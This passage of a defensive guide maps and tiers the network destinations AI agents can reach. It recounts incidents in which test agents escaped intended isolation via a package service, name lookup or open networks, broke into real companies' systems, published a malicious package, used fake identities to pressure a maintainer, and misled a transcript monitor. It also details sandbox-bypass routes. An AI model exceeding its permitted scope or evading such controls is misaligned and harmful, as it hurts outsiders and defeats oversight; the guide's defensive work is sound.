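The path search did worse on a second program, a note-taking application with 38 functions open to its user interface. It first reported that three of them could reach something dangerous, but 11 could. The search did not follow one-way messages between parts of the program, and it failed to recognise some software modules because their names had a prefix. The first program used neither feature, so the first test could not have exposed these faults. After repairs that took an afternoon, the search found all 11 functions and two newly planted holes.

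The eight-out-of-eight result is encouraging, but Takashita wrote both programs, built the search and chose the holes. The second program is probably the better guide to what happens when a reviewer uses a mapping tool on an unfamiliar system. A missing edge produces no warning and makes the system look safer than it is. A reviewer can use the same method by adding a known indirect route to a test copy of the network and checking that the search finds it.

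### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment with no direct internet access. The agents could install software packages through a shared internal service, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that this service had its own internet access for downloading them. The agents used this failure edge to reach the public internet, then broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into one other outside service.

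A list of these agents' direct destinations would have included the package service but no public hosts. A graph would have had a failure edge from the package service to the internet, as in the invented company's case. It would also have needed edges between agents. OpenAI meant many of them to work separately, but they could leave messages for one another in the package service, a shared resource of the kind Parisel describes.

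Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic failure of isolation, since every isolated agent could reach one shared component with network access. That seems right about the network's layout, so a reviewer could have mapped the dangerous connection without predicting what the models would do. OpenAI also had a warning about six weeks before the break-in began. Its technical report on the incident says an internal team noticed disallowed internet access in late May.

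### What OpenAI changed in its network

OpenAI's report lists changes across its research network, and most of them remove edges from the graph or make a failure edge harder to use:

| OpenAI's change | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|
| Limits outgoing traffic to approved destinations, including traffic through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links | Removes direct edges and many indirect ones |
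| Bars high-risk or untrusted workloads from direct and transitive internet access | Allows no path of any length to a live public host |
| Gives those workloads only a cached internet service, where their work needs it | Replaces live sites with stored copies |
| Isolates, restricts or replaces the supporting services that workloads can still use | Removes failure edges |
| Prevents workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits | Stops new edges from appearing during a run |
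| Applies separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster of machines around it | Keeps a route closed unless both controls fail |

"Transitive" access means access through something else, so the ban covers both indirect and direct access. Other research workloads may also use the cached service, and OpenAI can let them fetch live pages case by case. OpenAI also monitors the remaining connections for intrusions, stolen data and unusual traffic volumes.

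OpenAI aims to prevent any single compromise of a workload or supporting service from opening access to the internet or another internal network. A reviewer can test a graph for this by giving each design edge a length of 0 and each failure edge a length of 1. The length of the shortest path from an agent to "any public host" is the smallest number of failures that would give the agent that access. For the invented coding agent, that number is one because the mirror is the only barrier. It would be two if the company added a firewall that let the mirror connect only to the public registries. The count is reliable only if the barriers are independent, because a flaw in software they share could open both.

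The August changes did not close every path. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through the service that looks up internet names, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training run was safe, had assumed that the model could not access the live internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, added blocks at two independent layers and restricted lookups to an approved list. This edge arguably belonged in the design graph, since such a service routinely passes questions to outside servers. Reviewers can easily leave out name lookup because they may not think of it as a destination.

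OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for its models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that this is a stored copy of web material, and that agents may now communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact. OpenAI had kept a few connections for measurement, logging and authentication. When it had its own agents attack these connections, the agents found flaws "in almost every one of these services" that gave limited internet access, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the network rules.

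In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI also said that the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is compatible with the services having flaws, because exploiting those flaws would probably have set off an alarm. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), network and cloud barriers cut the whole training cluster off from the internet. OpenAI still says that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it also monitors the models.

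These measures are for training and testing unreleased models. A company that runs agents like the invented support agent can't keep them fully offline, because they need to send mail. But it can adopt the rule that a supporting service should have no more internet access than its own work requires.

### Is a full graph too large to maintain?

Even a large company with thousands of services, many of which change every week, has enough computing power to keep a graph of them up to date. A breadth-first search takes time in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. Parisel's method takes longer because it compares every action of every agent with every action of every other agent. For 1,000 agents with 50 actions each, that is about 2.5 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes.

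Finding the edges is harder. Takashita's map of the trading program's main part had 534 functions and 1,328 edges, but the tool could not trace where about 70% of the calls led. A person had to establish that nearly all of these were harmless built-in operations and only three were real gaps in the map. Edges between network services are even harder to find, because another team or company may run the services and change them without notice.

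Agents start with no reach in the design by Tran and colleagues, so there would be less to map. Each task would receive a narrow, revocable permission that specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose. A checkpoint beside each agent would allow, edit or refuse every message to another agent and every outside call. Delegation would then create only edges that the policy had approved. However, this is a reference design without test results. Because the checkpoints are beside the agents, a package mirror with an open internet connection would still have its failure edge.

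The objection is convincing against a graph of everything, but a reach map can be much smaller. The reviewer can leave out services that no agent can reach, use one node for identical copies, and stop tracing a path once it reaches "any public host". Scripts can produce many of the edges from firewall rules and configuration files, and rerun the search whenever these change. Parisel likewise recommends recomputing the graph whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change.

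Failure edges should take less work to maintain than design edges. Because OpenAI's agents found flaws in nearly every supporting service, the reviewer can assume that any service could fail and only needs to record what the network would then let it contact. Design edges are harder to record, particularly for services that other companies run, because the documentation may not show where requests go. When it doesn't, the accurate entry is a single node marked "unknown", with the name of someone who will ask the supplier.

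## Testing the list against what the agent can really contact

A reviewer builds the inventory and the graph by reading settings, documentation and firewall rules. But settings can fail to take effect, and documentation can be wrong. Three tests compare the list with the running system:

- A *log review* finds the destinations an agent has contacted. It can prove that a contact happened, but not that other contacts are impossible.
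- *Configuration analysis* computes which paths the network's rules permit, including paths nobody has used. It is only as good as its model of the rules.
- A *connection test* tries to contact a host from inside the agent's environment. It gives direct evidence about one route at one moment.

### An offline exercise that was online

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had been on the internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The exercises ran in an environment provided by an outside partner, Irregular. Because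 of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet without either of them knowing.

Anthropic went looking after OpenAI disclosed its own July incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations:

- In four runs of one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and the model attacked the real company.
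- In another run, a model published a booby-trapped package on the public Python registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour.
- In the remaining run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The models were supposed to reach only a closed practice network, but the route to the public internet was open, so they could reach it without breaking out. A connection test before the first run would probably have exposed the open route. Anthropic says that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

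The models misjudged whether they were connected to the real internet. Anthropic reported after a longer investigation that one model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real and concluded that it was on a full replica. Another, Claude Mythos 5, treated the machines' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged the environment. Asking an agent whether it is online is therefore no substitute for testing the network.

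### What a log review can support

The July review missed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on a search by AI agents, and that search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The July review had covered only runs that Anthropic believed could have been online, so when Anthropic wrongly believed an environment was offline, it also left that environment's runs out of the review.

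Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass checked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This search was better designed than the July review because it selected runs by what their transcripts contained instead of by which environments were supposed to be online.

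The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* notes that almost no other developer could run a search on that scale, and that the January incident still went undiscovered until August. The search is much easier for a company with three agents, provided it kept its network logs.

After a first scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) wrote that it "currently" had "no evidence of any agents hacking third parties". A log review can support little more than that. Showing that no agent could have done so would require evidence about which routes were open.

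A transcript records the model's tool calls and their results, so it may omit a connection that a program opened in the background. A network log can record that connection, but usually not the reason for it. The reviewer should take the list of destinations from network logs and use transcripts to explain the surprising ones. Blocked attempts belong in a separate list because the program tried to contact those destinations but couldn't.

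Transcripts can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning in the transcript led it to believe that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is one incident and one monitor, but removing the reasoning is an easy precaution when a reviewer only needs to know which hosts an agent contacted.

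### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent contacts a destination in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that a log of n runs misses the destination entirely is

(1 − p)^n

If the agent uses a destination in 0.5% of its runs, the probability that a log of 300 runs misses it is 0.995^300, or about 22%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 598 runs, which can be approximated as 3/p, or 600, where p is the fraction of runs that use the destination. If a destination doesn't appear in 300 runs, the same approximation lets the reviewer say with 95% confidence only that the agent uses it in less than about 1% of runs.

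These figures are too optimistic when runs resemble one another. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and one task in 200 always needs a certain host. The repeats add no information, so the log contains only 30 independent observations. The chance of missing the host is 0.995^30, or about 86%.

Anthropic's incidents were clustered in this way. Four of the six runs in the July report came from a single exercise, and the cause was the name of that exercise's target. Running a different exercise thousands of times would not have revealed the problem.

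Sampling the logs makes rare events even easier to miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that before July, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random sample of 10,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had a 64% chance of missing all six.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same. A software update can add a new destination, and an attacker's instructions can send an agent to a host it has never used before. If an agent can contact a host but has had no reason to, p is zero and the host won't appear in the logs, however many runs they cover. Logs therefore can't show everything the agent can reach.

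### Computing paths from the configuration

Cloud providers offer tools that work out where traffic could go without sending any. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* describes one from Amazon's cloud business. It builds a model of a customer's network from its settings, and the user then names a source, a destination, a port and a protocol. For a connection from the invented coding agent's machine to the internet on port 443, the main checks would be:

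1. Do the firewall rules attached to the machine allow outgoing traffic to port 443?
2. Do the rules for that part of the network allow it too?
3. Does the routing table have a route for outside addresses?
4. Does that route lead to the gateway between the company's network and the internet?

If every answer is yes, the tool displays the shortest path. If not, it identifies a component that blocks the traffic, though AWS warns there may be others. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the result how many barriers would have to fail before the path opened.

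AWS says the tool uses automated reasoning to determine which traffic flows are feasible. Such tools generally turn the rules into logical conditions and search for a packet and a route that satisfy all of them, so the tool doesn't have to try every address in turn.

A reach map also needs to show which paths lead from any agent's machine to the internet. AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026) describes a second tool, which looks for paths that match criteria the customer specifies. The tool returns a varied selection of the matching paths, not necessarily all of them, and two analyses of the same network may give different findings.

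These tools have gaps that matter for agents:

| Gap | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Neither AWS tool analyses IPv6, the newer system of network addresses | Open IPv6 routes are missing |
| Reachability Analyzer doesn't support firewall rules written as lists of domain names | The tool can't check an allowlist of names in the firewall |
| Network Access Analyzer ignores the rules of network firewalls | Some reported paths may in fact be blocked |
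| Network Access Analyzer omits paths through other accounts or regions | Some open paths are missing |

A missing path is more serious than a false one because it can leave a dangerous route off the map, while a false path wastes some of the reviewer's time. The reviewer should therefore treat an empty result as "no path found" rather than "no path exists".

Google Cloud's *Connectivity Tests overview* describes a similar tool that simulates a packet's progress through the network step by step until the network delivers or drops it. For some routes, the tool also sends real test packets. It reports a destination as reachable if at least 95% of them arrive and unreachable if none do. For a host on the internet, the real packets test the route only as far as the edge of Google's network.

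Google's two methods can give different results because the simulation uses settings, which may not match the current state of the network. Google warns that even a result of "could be delivered" doesn't guarantee that traffic will get through. If several routes lead to a destination, each test packet takes one at random, and there may be too few packets to cover them all.

Both providers' tools trace packets, so a path to the invented package mirror ends at the mirror. The tools don't show that the mirror makes requests for its callers. The reviewer has to run the analysis again with the mirror as the source to find its failure edges.

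### Trying a connection from inside

A connection test should use hosts that the organisation owns. Scanning strangers' machines to see which ones answer may alarm or harm them, and a tester who owns both ends can also check what arrived. The invented company could do it as follows:

1. Set up a test host outside the company's network, under a domain the company owns, and leave it off every allowlist. The host logs everything it receives.
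2. Contact it from an unrestricted machine to confirm that it works.
3. From inside the agent's environment, contact a permitted host. This should succeed.
4. From the same place, contact the test host with a random code in the request. This should fail.
5. Look for the block in the proxy or firewall log, and for the code in the test host's log.

Without steps 2 and 3, a broken test host or a network fault would look like a successful block. Step 5 shows which control stopped the request and whether anything got out first. Docker likewise advises users of its cloud sandboxes to attempt the connection from inside and then read the log of decisions. Reading the policy Docker displays for a sandbox isn't enough, because it doesn't show the full combination of rules that apply.

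The test has to run under the agent's own account, mode and environment, since any of these can change the result. A script in the agent's shell tests the network controls. The reviewer should also have the agent make the same request through its normal tools, because a fetch tool may take a different route.

A failed request shows only that the controls blocked that request. They might still allow requests to other unlisted hosts, or to the same host on another port. A successful request is stronger evidence because it proves that at least one route is open.

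### Routes that an ordinary web request doesn't test

Most people test a block by trying to open a web page. Several other routes need tests of their own.

Contacting a host by name first requires a **name lookup**, which finds the host's numeric address, usually by querying a name server. The query may reach an outside server even if the firewall then blocks the connection, and a program can hide data in the name it looks up. In OpenAI's September incident, a model used name lookup to reach an outside chatbot.

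To test the route, the reviewer looks up an invented name under the test domain and checks whether the domain's own name server received the query. Each test needs a new name, because name servers store earlier answers and may not pass on a repeated query.

A proxy doesn't necessarily close this route. According to a bug report in GitLab's issue tracker, parts of GitLab's agent platform fail unless the host machine can look up public names itself, even when it has a proxy. An administrator who allows name lookup to fix this may also allow it for other programs on the machine. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a stricter setup for testing Chrome's browsing agent. The sandbox captures each connection before it can reach an outside name server and sends it to a local proxy, which serves an imitation of the site.

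**IPv6.** Many hosts have both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address, and a rule that covers one may not cover the other. Docker, for example, lets customers write rules for ranges of either kind. The reviewer should test each address separately, because a program that can choose between them may use the blocked one, and the reviewer would then miss the open route. This test matters more for AWS customers, because neither of the AWS tools above would find that route.

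The test should cover more than web traffic, which normally uses ports 80 and 443. Remote logins, mail and databases use other ports. Docker describes the proxy in its local sandboxes as handling HTTP and HTTPS, the web's protocols. With any proxy of this kind, the reviewer needs to find out what happens to other traffic. The test host should listen on a few common ports and one unusual one. It should also accept UDP, a way of sending data without first setting up a connection.

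**Traffic that bypasses the proxy.** Many programs get the proxy's address from an environment variable, which a program can ignore. To test for this, the reviewer can clear the variable and try to contact the test host directly. If the attempt succeeds, the allowlist restricts only the programs that use the proxy. A firewall rule can prevent the bypass by blocking all outgoing traffic except the proxy's.

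Set-up scripts need the same tests, run from inside the scripts. GitLab runs these scripts outside the sandbox, so a test that starts after the sandbox has started would miss what the scripts can reach.

### When the sandbox does not start

GitLab's sandbox works only if the job runs on a GitLab runner (a machine set up to run such jobs) and the job's image (the packaged system it runs in) includes Anthropic's sandbox software. The job also needs permission to create the isolated views of users and files that the software requires.

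If any condition fails, the job by default runs unprotected, with only a warning in its log. The agent can then contact anything its runner can. GitLab notes that "a flow can run fine and still be unprotected," and nobody has a reason to read the log of a job that finishes normally.

The setting "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable" makes such jobs fail instead. A project's configuration file can't switch it off.

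The remaining weakness is that the job checks for the sandbox by looking for a command named `srt`, and a custom image or set-up script can determine which program runs under that name. GitLab therefore says the requirement can't guarantee isolation in projects that use either. For jobs that may run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends limiting outgoing traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the runner.

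A reviewer can find past jobs that ran without a sandbox by searching old job logs for the warning "running command directly without sandbox". The network logs from those jobs need a closer look. For current jobs, GitLab suggests testing the sandbox with a flow that prints evidence of whether it is working. A good test would be to have the flow try to contact the company's test host, and to repeat this for every image the agents use.

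NVIDIA's sandbox policy offers a similar choice between continuing and stopping when the sandbox can't apply a file rule. The `best_effort` setting skips the rule and logs a warning, while `hard_requirement` prevents the sandbox from starting. The strict option will sometimes stop useful work because of a small fault, but it is usually better for an agent that runs unattended, since nobody is likely to read the warning.

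### Anthropic's rules for partners

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In August 2026 it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to these practices:

- By default, the environment has no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the environment.
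- The partner verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- The model under test looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing its configuration and then by trying to escape. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and the model must stop and report if it gets out.
- The partner confirms that the exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible.
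- The prompt states what is in and out of scope, and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, but "You do not have internet access" is not.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The rule to check the configuration before every evaluation addresses the July failure most directly. Unlike an ordinary connection test, the escape attempt may find routes that the reviewer never thought to try. It is also riskier, so Anthropic recommends putting the sandbox inside a second one.

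The rule about wording doesn't change what a model can contact, but it avoids giving the model a false description of its environment. If the July prompts had told the models not to use the internet, that instruction would still have applied when the network turned out to be open.

Anthropic follows the same practices internally. It also scanned transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its permitted scope.

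### When the tests disagree

The three tests can disagree in six ways. In this table, "log" means that a network log records a completed contact, and "analysis" means that the computed rules permit one:

| Log | Analysis | Connection test | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | succeeds | The analysis omits a route, such as IPv6, or a control isn't running | Record the destination as reachable and find the route |
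| yes | no | fails | The rules changed after the contact, or another program or account made it | Compare dates and identify the sender |
| yes | yes | fails | The host is down, or the test used a different method from the agent | Repeat the test with the agent's own program |
| no | yes | succeeds | The agent can contact the host but hasn't during the log period | Keep the destination on the list |
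| no | yes | fails | A control outside the model, such as a proxy, blocks the request | Find the block in that control's log |
| no | no | succeeds | A route exists that neither the log nor the analysis covers | Stop unattended runs until somebody explains it |

A completed contact in a log or test outweighs an analysis that found no path to the destination. A failed test is weaker evidence, so the destination should stay on the list until the reviewer knows what blocked the connection.

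If all three tests are negative, the reviewer can be fairly confident about that host on that route. The result holds only until somebody changes the rules, which is one reason to repeat the review.

### From 41 destinations to 44

The invented company collected 90 days of logs from its proxy, its firewall and its set-up jobs. The logs show completed contacts with 29 destinations. Of these, 26 are among the 41 granted destinations in the inventory, and three are in no record.

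One of the three is licence.example.net, which receives the coding agent's licence check every 90 days. The wildcard *.example.net had always allowed it, but the reviewer hadn't known the host existed. The other two are download hosts. A set-up script starts an installer that contacts them, but their names don't appear in the script.

Adding the three brings the number of known direct destinations to 44. The coordinating agent can reach all of them by delegating, so its total by design rises from 47 to 50.

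The other 15 granted destinations don't appear in the logs. They stay on the list, marked "not observed in 90 days", because the agents can still contact them.

The company also ran connection tests from the coding agent's environment. The firewall blocked the test host over IPv4, but the host answered over IPv6. The agent could therefore have contacted any public host with an IPv6 address, although the test added no named destination to the list. The company extended its firewall rules to IPv6 and repeated the test, and this time the connection failed as it should.

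## Sorting destinations into risk tiers

The invented company now has 44 known direct destinations, too many to review with equal care. Risk tiers determine how much approval and review each one gets. A host name isn't enough to assign a tier, because one host may offer many functions and the agent may need only some of them.

### An allowlist entry permits everything at the address

Claude Cowork once sent a user's files to an attacker's account through an address on its allowlist. The address belonged to Anthropic and accepted files for any Anthropic account, as long as the request carried a key for that account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address exposes every function there to misuse.

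Removing the address would have broken the product, so Anthropic restricted which requests could reach it. A proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now intercepts each request to the address and rejects it unless it carries the temporary token issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks headers (extra fields in a request) that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. The check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

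Anthropic's well-tested isolation software held up in this case, but an allowlist proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. A company that builds its own credential check should therefore test it with two accounts it owns. The check should accept a request with the agent's credential and reject the same request with the other account's credential.

### Six questions about each destination

The tier depends on what an agent could do at the destination, including things nobody intends it to do. These six questions cover most of that:

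| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The company | A known outside organisation | Strangers, or nobody knows |
| Does it accept free-form data? | No, or only company staff can read the data | Only in the address of a read request, or where only the company and its supplier can read it | Yes, and outsiders can read it |
| Which credential does the agent hold there? | None, or one that reads ordinary material | One that can change a single project | One that reads customer data, changes many projects or acts in the company's name |
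| Can it run code or fetch other addresses? | No | It fetches from a fixed list | It runs code that the agent supplies |
| Can the company undo the harm? | There is nothing to undo | Yes, from backups or earlier versions | No |
| Could outsiders be hurt? | No | Only if an employee acts on the result | Yes, directly |

The credential question should also cover credentials an attacker could supply. In the Cowork case, the user's own credential was harmless, but the attacker supplied another. If a service accepts uploads to any customer's account, it rates "high" on free-form data unless something checks whose credential each request carries.

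If the reviewer doesn't know an answer, it counts as high risk until somebody finds out. Otherwise the least understood destinations would get the lightest review.

A fourth tier, prohibited, is for destinations that would let an agent bypass the other limits by contacting any host, obtaining credentials it was not meant to have, or changing its own restrictions.

### Rules for each tier

| Tier | Approval | Review |
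|---|---|---|
| Low | A standing rule can cover every agent | Once a year |
| Medium | Each agent needs a recorded purpose and a named owner for the grant | Every six months |
| High | Each grant needs its own decision, the narrowest workable access and an end date | Every 90 days, including a look at how the agent used it |
| Prohibited | No approval is possible unless the environment changes first | A monthly connection test to confirm the block |

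The review intervals are starting points, and no published standard sets them. A destination also needs a new review when its owner or functions change, or when the company gives the agent a more capable model.

Prohibited destinations should have explicit deny rules where the product supports them. Leaving a host off the allowlist blocks it only until somebody adds a broader rule. In Codex, for example, a single asterisk allows every public host that no deny rule covers, and OpenAI advises treating that setting as broad network access.

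### Why the worst answer sets the tier

Averaging the answers can understate a destination's risk. If the company scored each answer 0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high, the file-sharing host uploads.example.net would score 2 on four questions, because strangers control it, outsiders can read what it receives, nobody can recall a leaked file, and a leak could hurt customers. It would score 0 on the other two, because the agent has no credential there and the host neither runs code nor fetches anything. The average is 8/6, or about 1.3, which rounds to medium, even though the two low scores do nothing to prevent a leak. Adding another question that scored 0 would lower the average further.

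The worst-answer rule does put many destinations in the high tier. If each question had a 10% chance of a high answer, independently of the others, the share of destinations in the high tier would be

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%

Real answers tend to be correlated, so the share of destinations in the high tier should be smaller. But if a company puts half its destinations there, its reviewers will probably rush their approvals, as Claude Code's users did when they faced too many prompts. The remedy is to change the answers, for instance by limiting a host to read requests or removing a credential. Raising the threshold for the high tier would shorten the list without making any destination safer.

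### Services that contact other services

An intermediary takes at least the tier of the riskiest thing it can reach by design:

tier of a service = the higher of its own tier and the highest tier it can reach by design

The hypothetical mail tool server belonged in the prohibited tier when it could preview any public link. It is now limited to previewing six medium-risk sites, but it also passes messages to the outgoing mail gateway, which is high-risk, so the tool server is high-risk too.

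An intermediary's risk tier depends on what it will do for its caller. A public package registry lets people publish packages, but the company's mirror only downloads them, so the mirror gets the medium tier assigned to reading from the registry.

Failure edges, the connections that open only if a service fails or somebody takes it over, need a milder rule. If they counted in full, every service on a machine with open internet access would be prohibited, and little work would get done. But OpenAI's July incident began with this kind of connection, so ignoring them would be worse. A reasonable compromise is to put a service in the high tier if one failure would open a prohibited destination. The invented mirror is in the high tier for this reason. It would drop to medium if a separate firewall let its machine contact only the public registries.

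### Six kinds of destination

| Destination | What decides the tier | Tier | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company wiki, through a read-only account | The company controls it and the agent can't change it | Low | Editing rights would make it medium, because other agents may read the pages |
| Package mirror with open internet access | One failure would expose the whole internet | High | A firewall limited to the registries would make it medium |
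| Code host where the agent can upload changes | Uploaded code may become public or start other programs | High | A rule that permits only downloads would make it medium |
| Mail service | Messages reach strangers and nobody can recall them | High | Restricting recipients to company staff would make it medium |
| Cloud metadata service | It may hand out the machine's own credentials | Prohibited | Nothing, as long as it can supply credentials |
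| Open internet | It includes every other kind of destination | Prohibited | A stored copy of selected pages would make it medium |

These tiers apply to a typical version of each service, and a particular one may belong in a different tier. For example, a code host that holds only public manuals is less risky than one whose main branch is deployed straight to production.

METR blocks the metadata service in every sandbox on its main evaluation platform, whatever an individual task requests. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the same platform can let agents download code from three large code hosts while blocking uploads, so it is practical to separate downloading from uploading.

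### The UK institute's incident

The *Incident Report* published in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The agents worked in isolated virtual machines, but AISI gave them open internet access to download tools and to show what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the model makers' filters against hacking.

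In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

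None of the agents broke out of the sandbox or needed to, because their permission to use "the internet" covered a code host, a file-transfer service and many other services. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* also reports that an OpenAI model opened accounts with six providers of name and tunnelling services. A tunnelling service gives a machine behind a firewall a public address, which can let others connect to it even if it was only permitted to connect out.

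An agent on the open internet can create accounts for itself, so a reviewer can't know in advance which credentials it will hold. The isolated machines protected AISI's other systems but not the software maintainer, which is why the last of the six questions is about outsiders.

The incident doesn't show how often ordinary agents with internet access behave this way. AISI had removed safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. However, a few cases are enough to assign a tier, because tiers depend on what could happen.

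AISI says it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer network controls and live monitoring into these exercises. AISI (2026) later wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

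A test with a short allowlist may understate what a model could do for a real attacker. A team that needs the open internet should design a separate environment for it, with an end date, no private data and a monitor that can stop the run. Ordinary business agents rarely have such a strong reason for open access.

### Allow, block or ask

Under OpenAI's policy for its own use of Codex, the agent may contact expected destinations, may not contact unwanted ones, and must get approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's (2026) sample configuration allows a Microsoft login page and every subdomain of openai.com, but blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com. Web searches use only OpenAI's stored index.

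This policy is easy to understand and lets routine work continue uninterrupted, but it sorts destinations by how familiar they are rather than how much harm they could do. The invented mail gateway is an expected destination but also one of the riskiest on the list. A company that uses the three groups therefore still needs risk tiers within the "allow" group. For example, the sample allows all of openai.com but has no rule about whose credential a request to those addresses carries.

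Under OpenAI's automatic review, a second agent rates each request in the "ask" group as low, medium, high or critical risk. Low-risk and medium-risk requests can proceed if policy allows, high-risk ones also need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. These levels resemble the four tiers, but they apply to a single action in context. The reviewer never sees requests to destinations that the sandbox already allows, so the company has to assess those destinations beforehand.

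Ready-made lists mix tiers even more. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a "common dependencies" preset of about 70 domains for the cloud version of Codex. The list includes package registries as well as github.com, google.com and azure.com. The preset reflects what developers often need and doesn't rank domains by risk, so a reviewer should assign a tier to each domain.

GitHub also turns on a recommended list by default for its Copilot coding agent. If the firewall blocks a request while Copilot is preparing a code change, a warning appears in the change's description. The code reviewer then learns that the agent tried to contact an unexpected destination, which is useful evidence when reassessing that destination's tier.

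### Scores for sandboxes

Other schemes rate the sandbox around the agent. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* is an open project that had scored 26 products when version 1.0 was released. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the network boundary, credentials and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4, for how hard the control is to bypass, and a granularity score from 0 to 3, for how precise it is.

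*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, which sets out the scoring rules, gives these values for common network controls:

| Network control | Strength | Granularity |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy settings that a program can ignore | 1 | 2 |
| Filter in the operating system that sees only addresses and ports | 3 | 2 |
| Proxy that decrypts requests, with traffic redirected to it by firewall rules | 2 | 3 |
| Proxy that decrypts requests, with traffic redirected to it by the operating system's core | 3 | 3 |
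| No network device at all | 4 | 1 |

These scores don't depend on which destinations are on the list. A sandbox that allows only a read-only manual gets the same network score as one that allows a public file-sharing site. The taxonomy therefore can't replace risk tiers, but it can help a reviewer decide whether to trust a tier. If a code host is rated medium-risk only because a rule blocks uploads, the control needs a granularity of 3 to recognise an upload and a strength of at least 2 so that the agent can't ignore it.

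TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains that the taxonomy counts a sandbox as protected against data theft only if its file, network and credential layers each score at least 2. The scores aren't averaged, so a strong file boundary can't compensate for an open network.

When a company combines two products, the taxonomy takes the higher score at each layer. This is right only if the stronger control covers the same traffic, which it does not if, for example, a fetch tool bypasses the stronger proxy.

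The published scores also call for caution. The taxonomy's rules limit a layer's strength to 1 if it has an escape hatch, yet Claude Code's network layer scores 3. Anthropic says that a persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user's click can get Claude Code to run a command outside the sandbox, which sounds like an escape hatch. Most of the scores come from documentation, and the project is still asking for corrections. TechRadar's columnist tried to score the environment in OpenAI's July incident but found too little public information to score three of the seven layers.

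### Whole hosts, or methods and paths

Assigning one risk tier to each host is simple and works with any firewall that filters by hostname. But the host's riskiest function sets the tier for every agent, so an agent that only downloads code gets the same strict review as one that uploads it.

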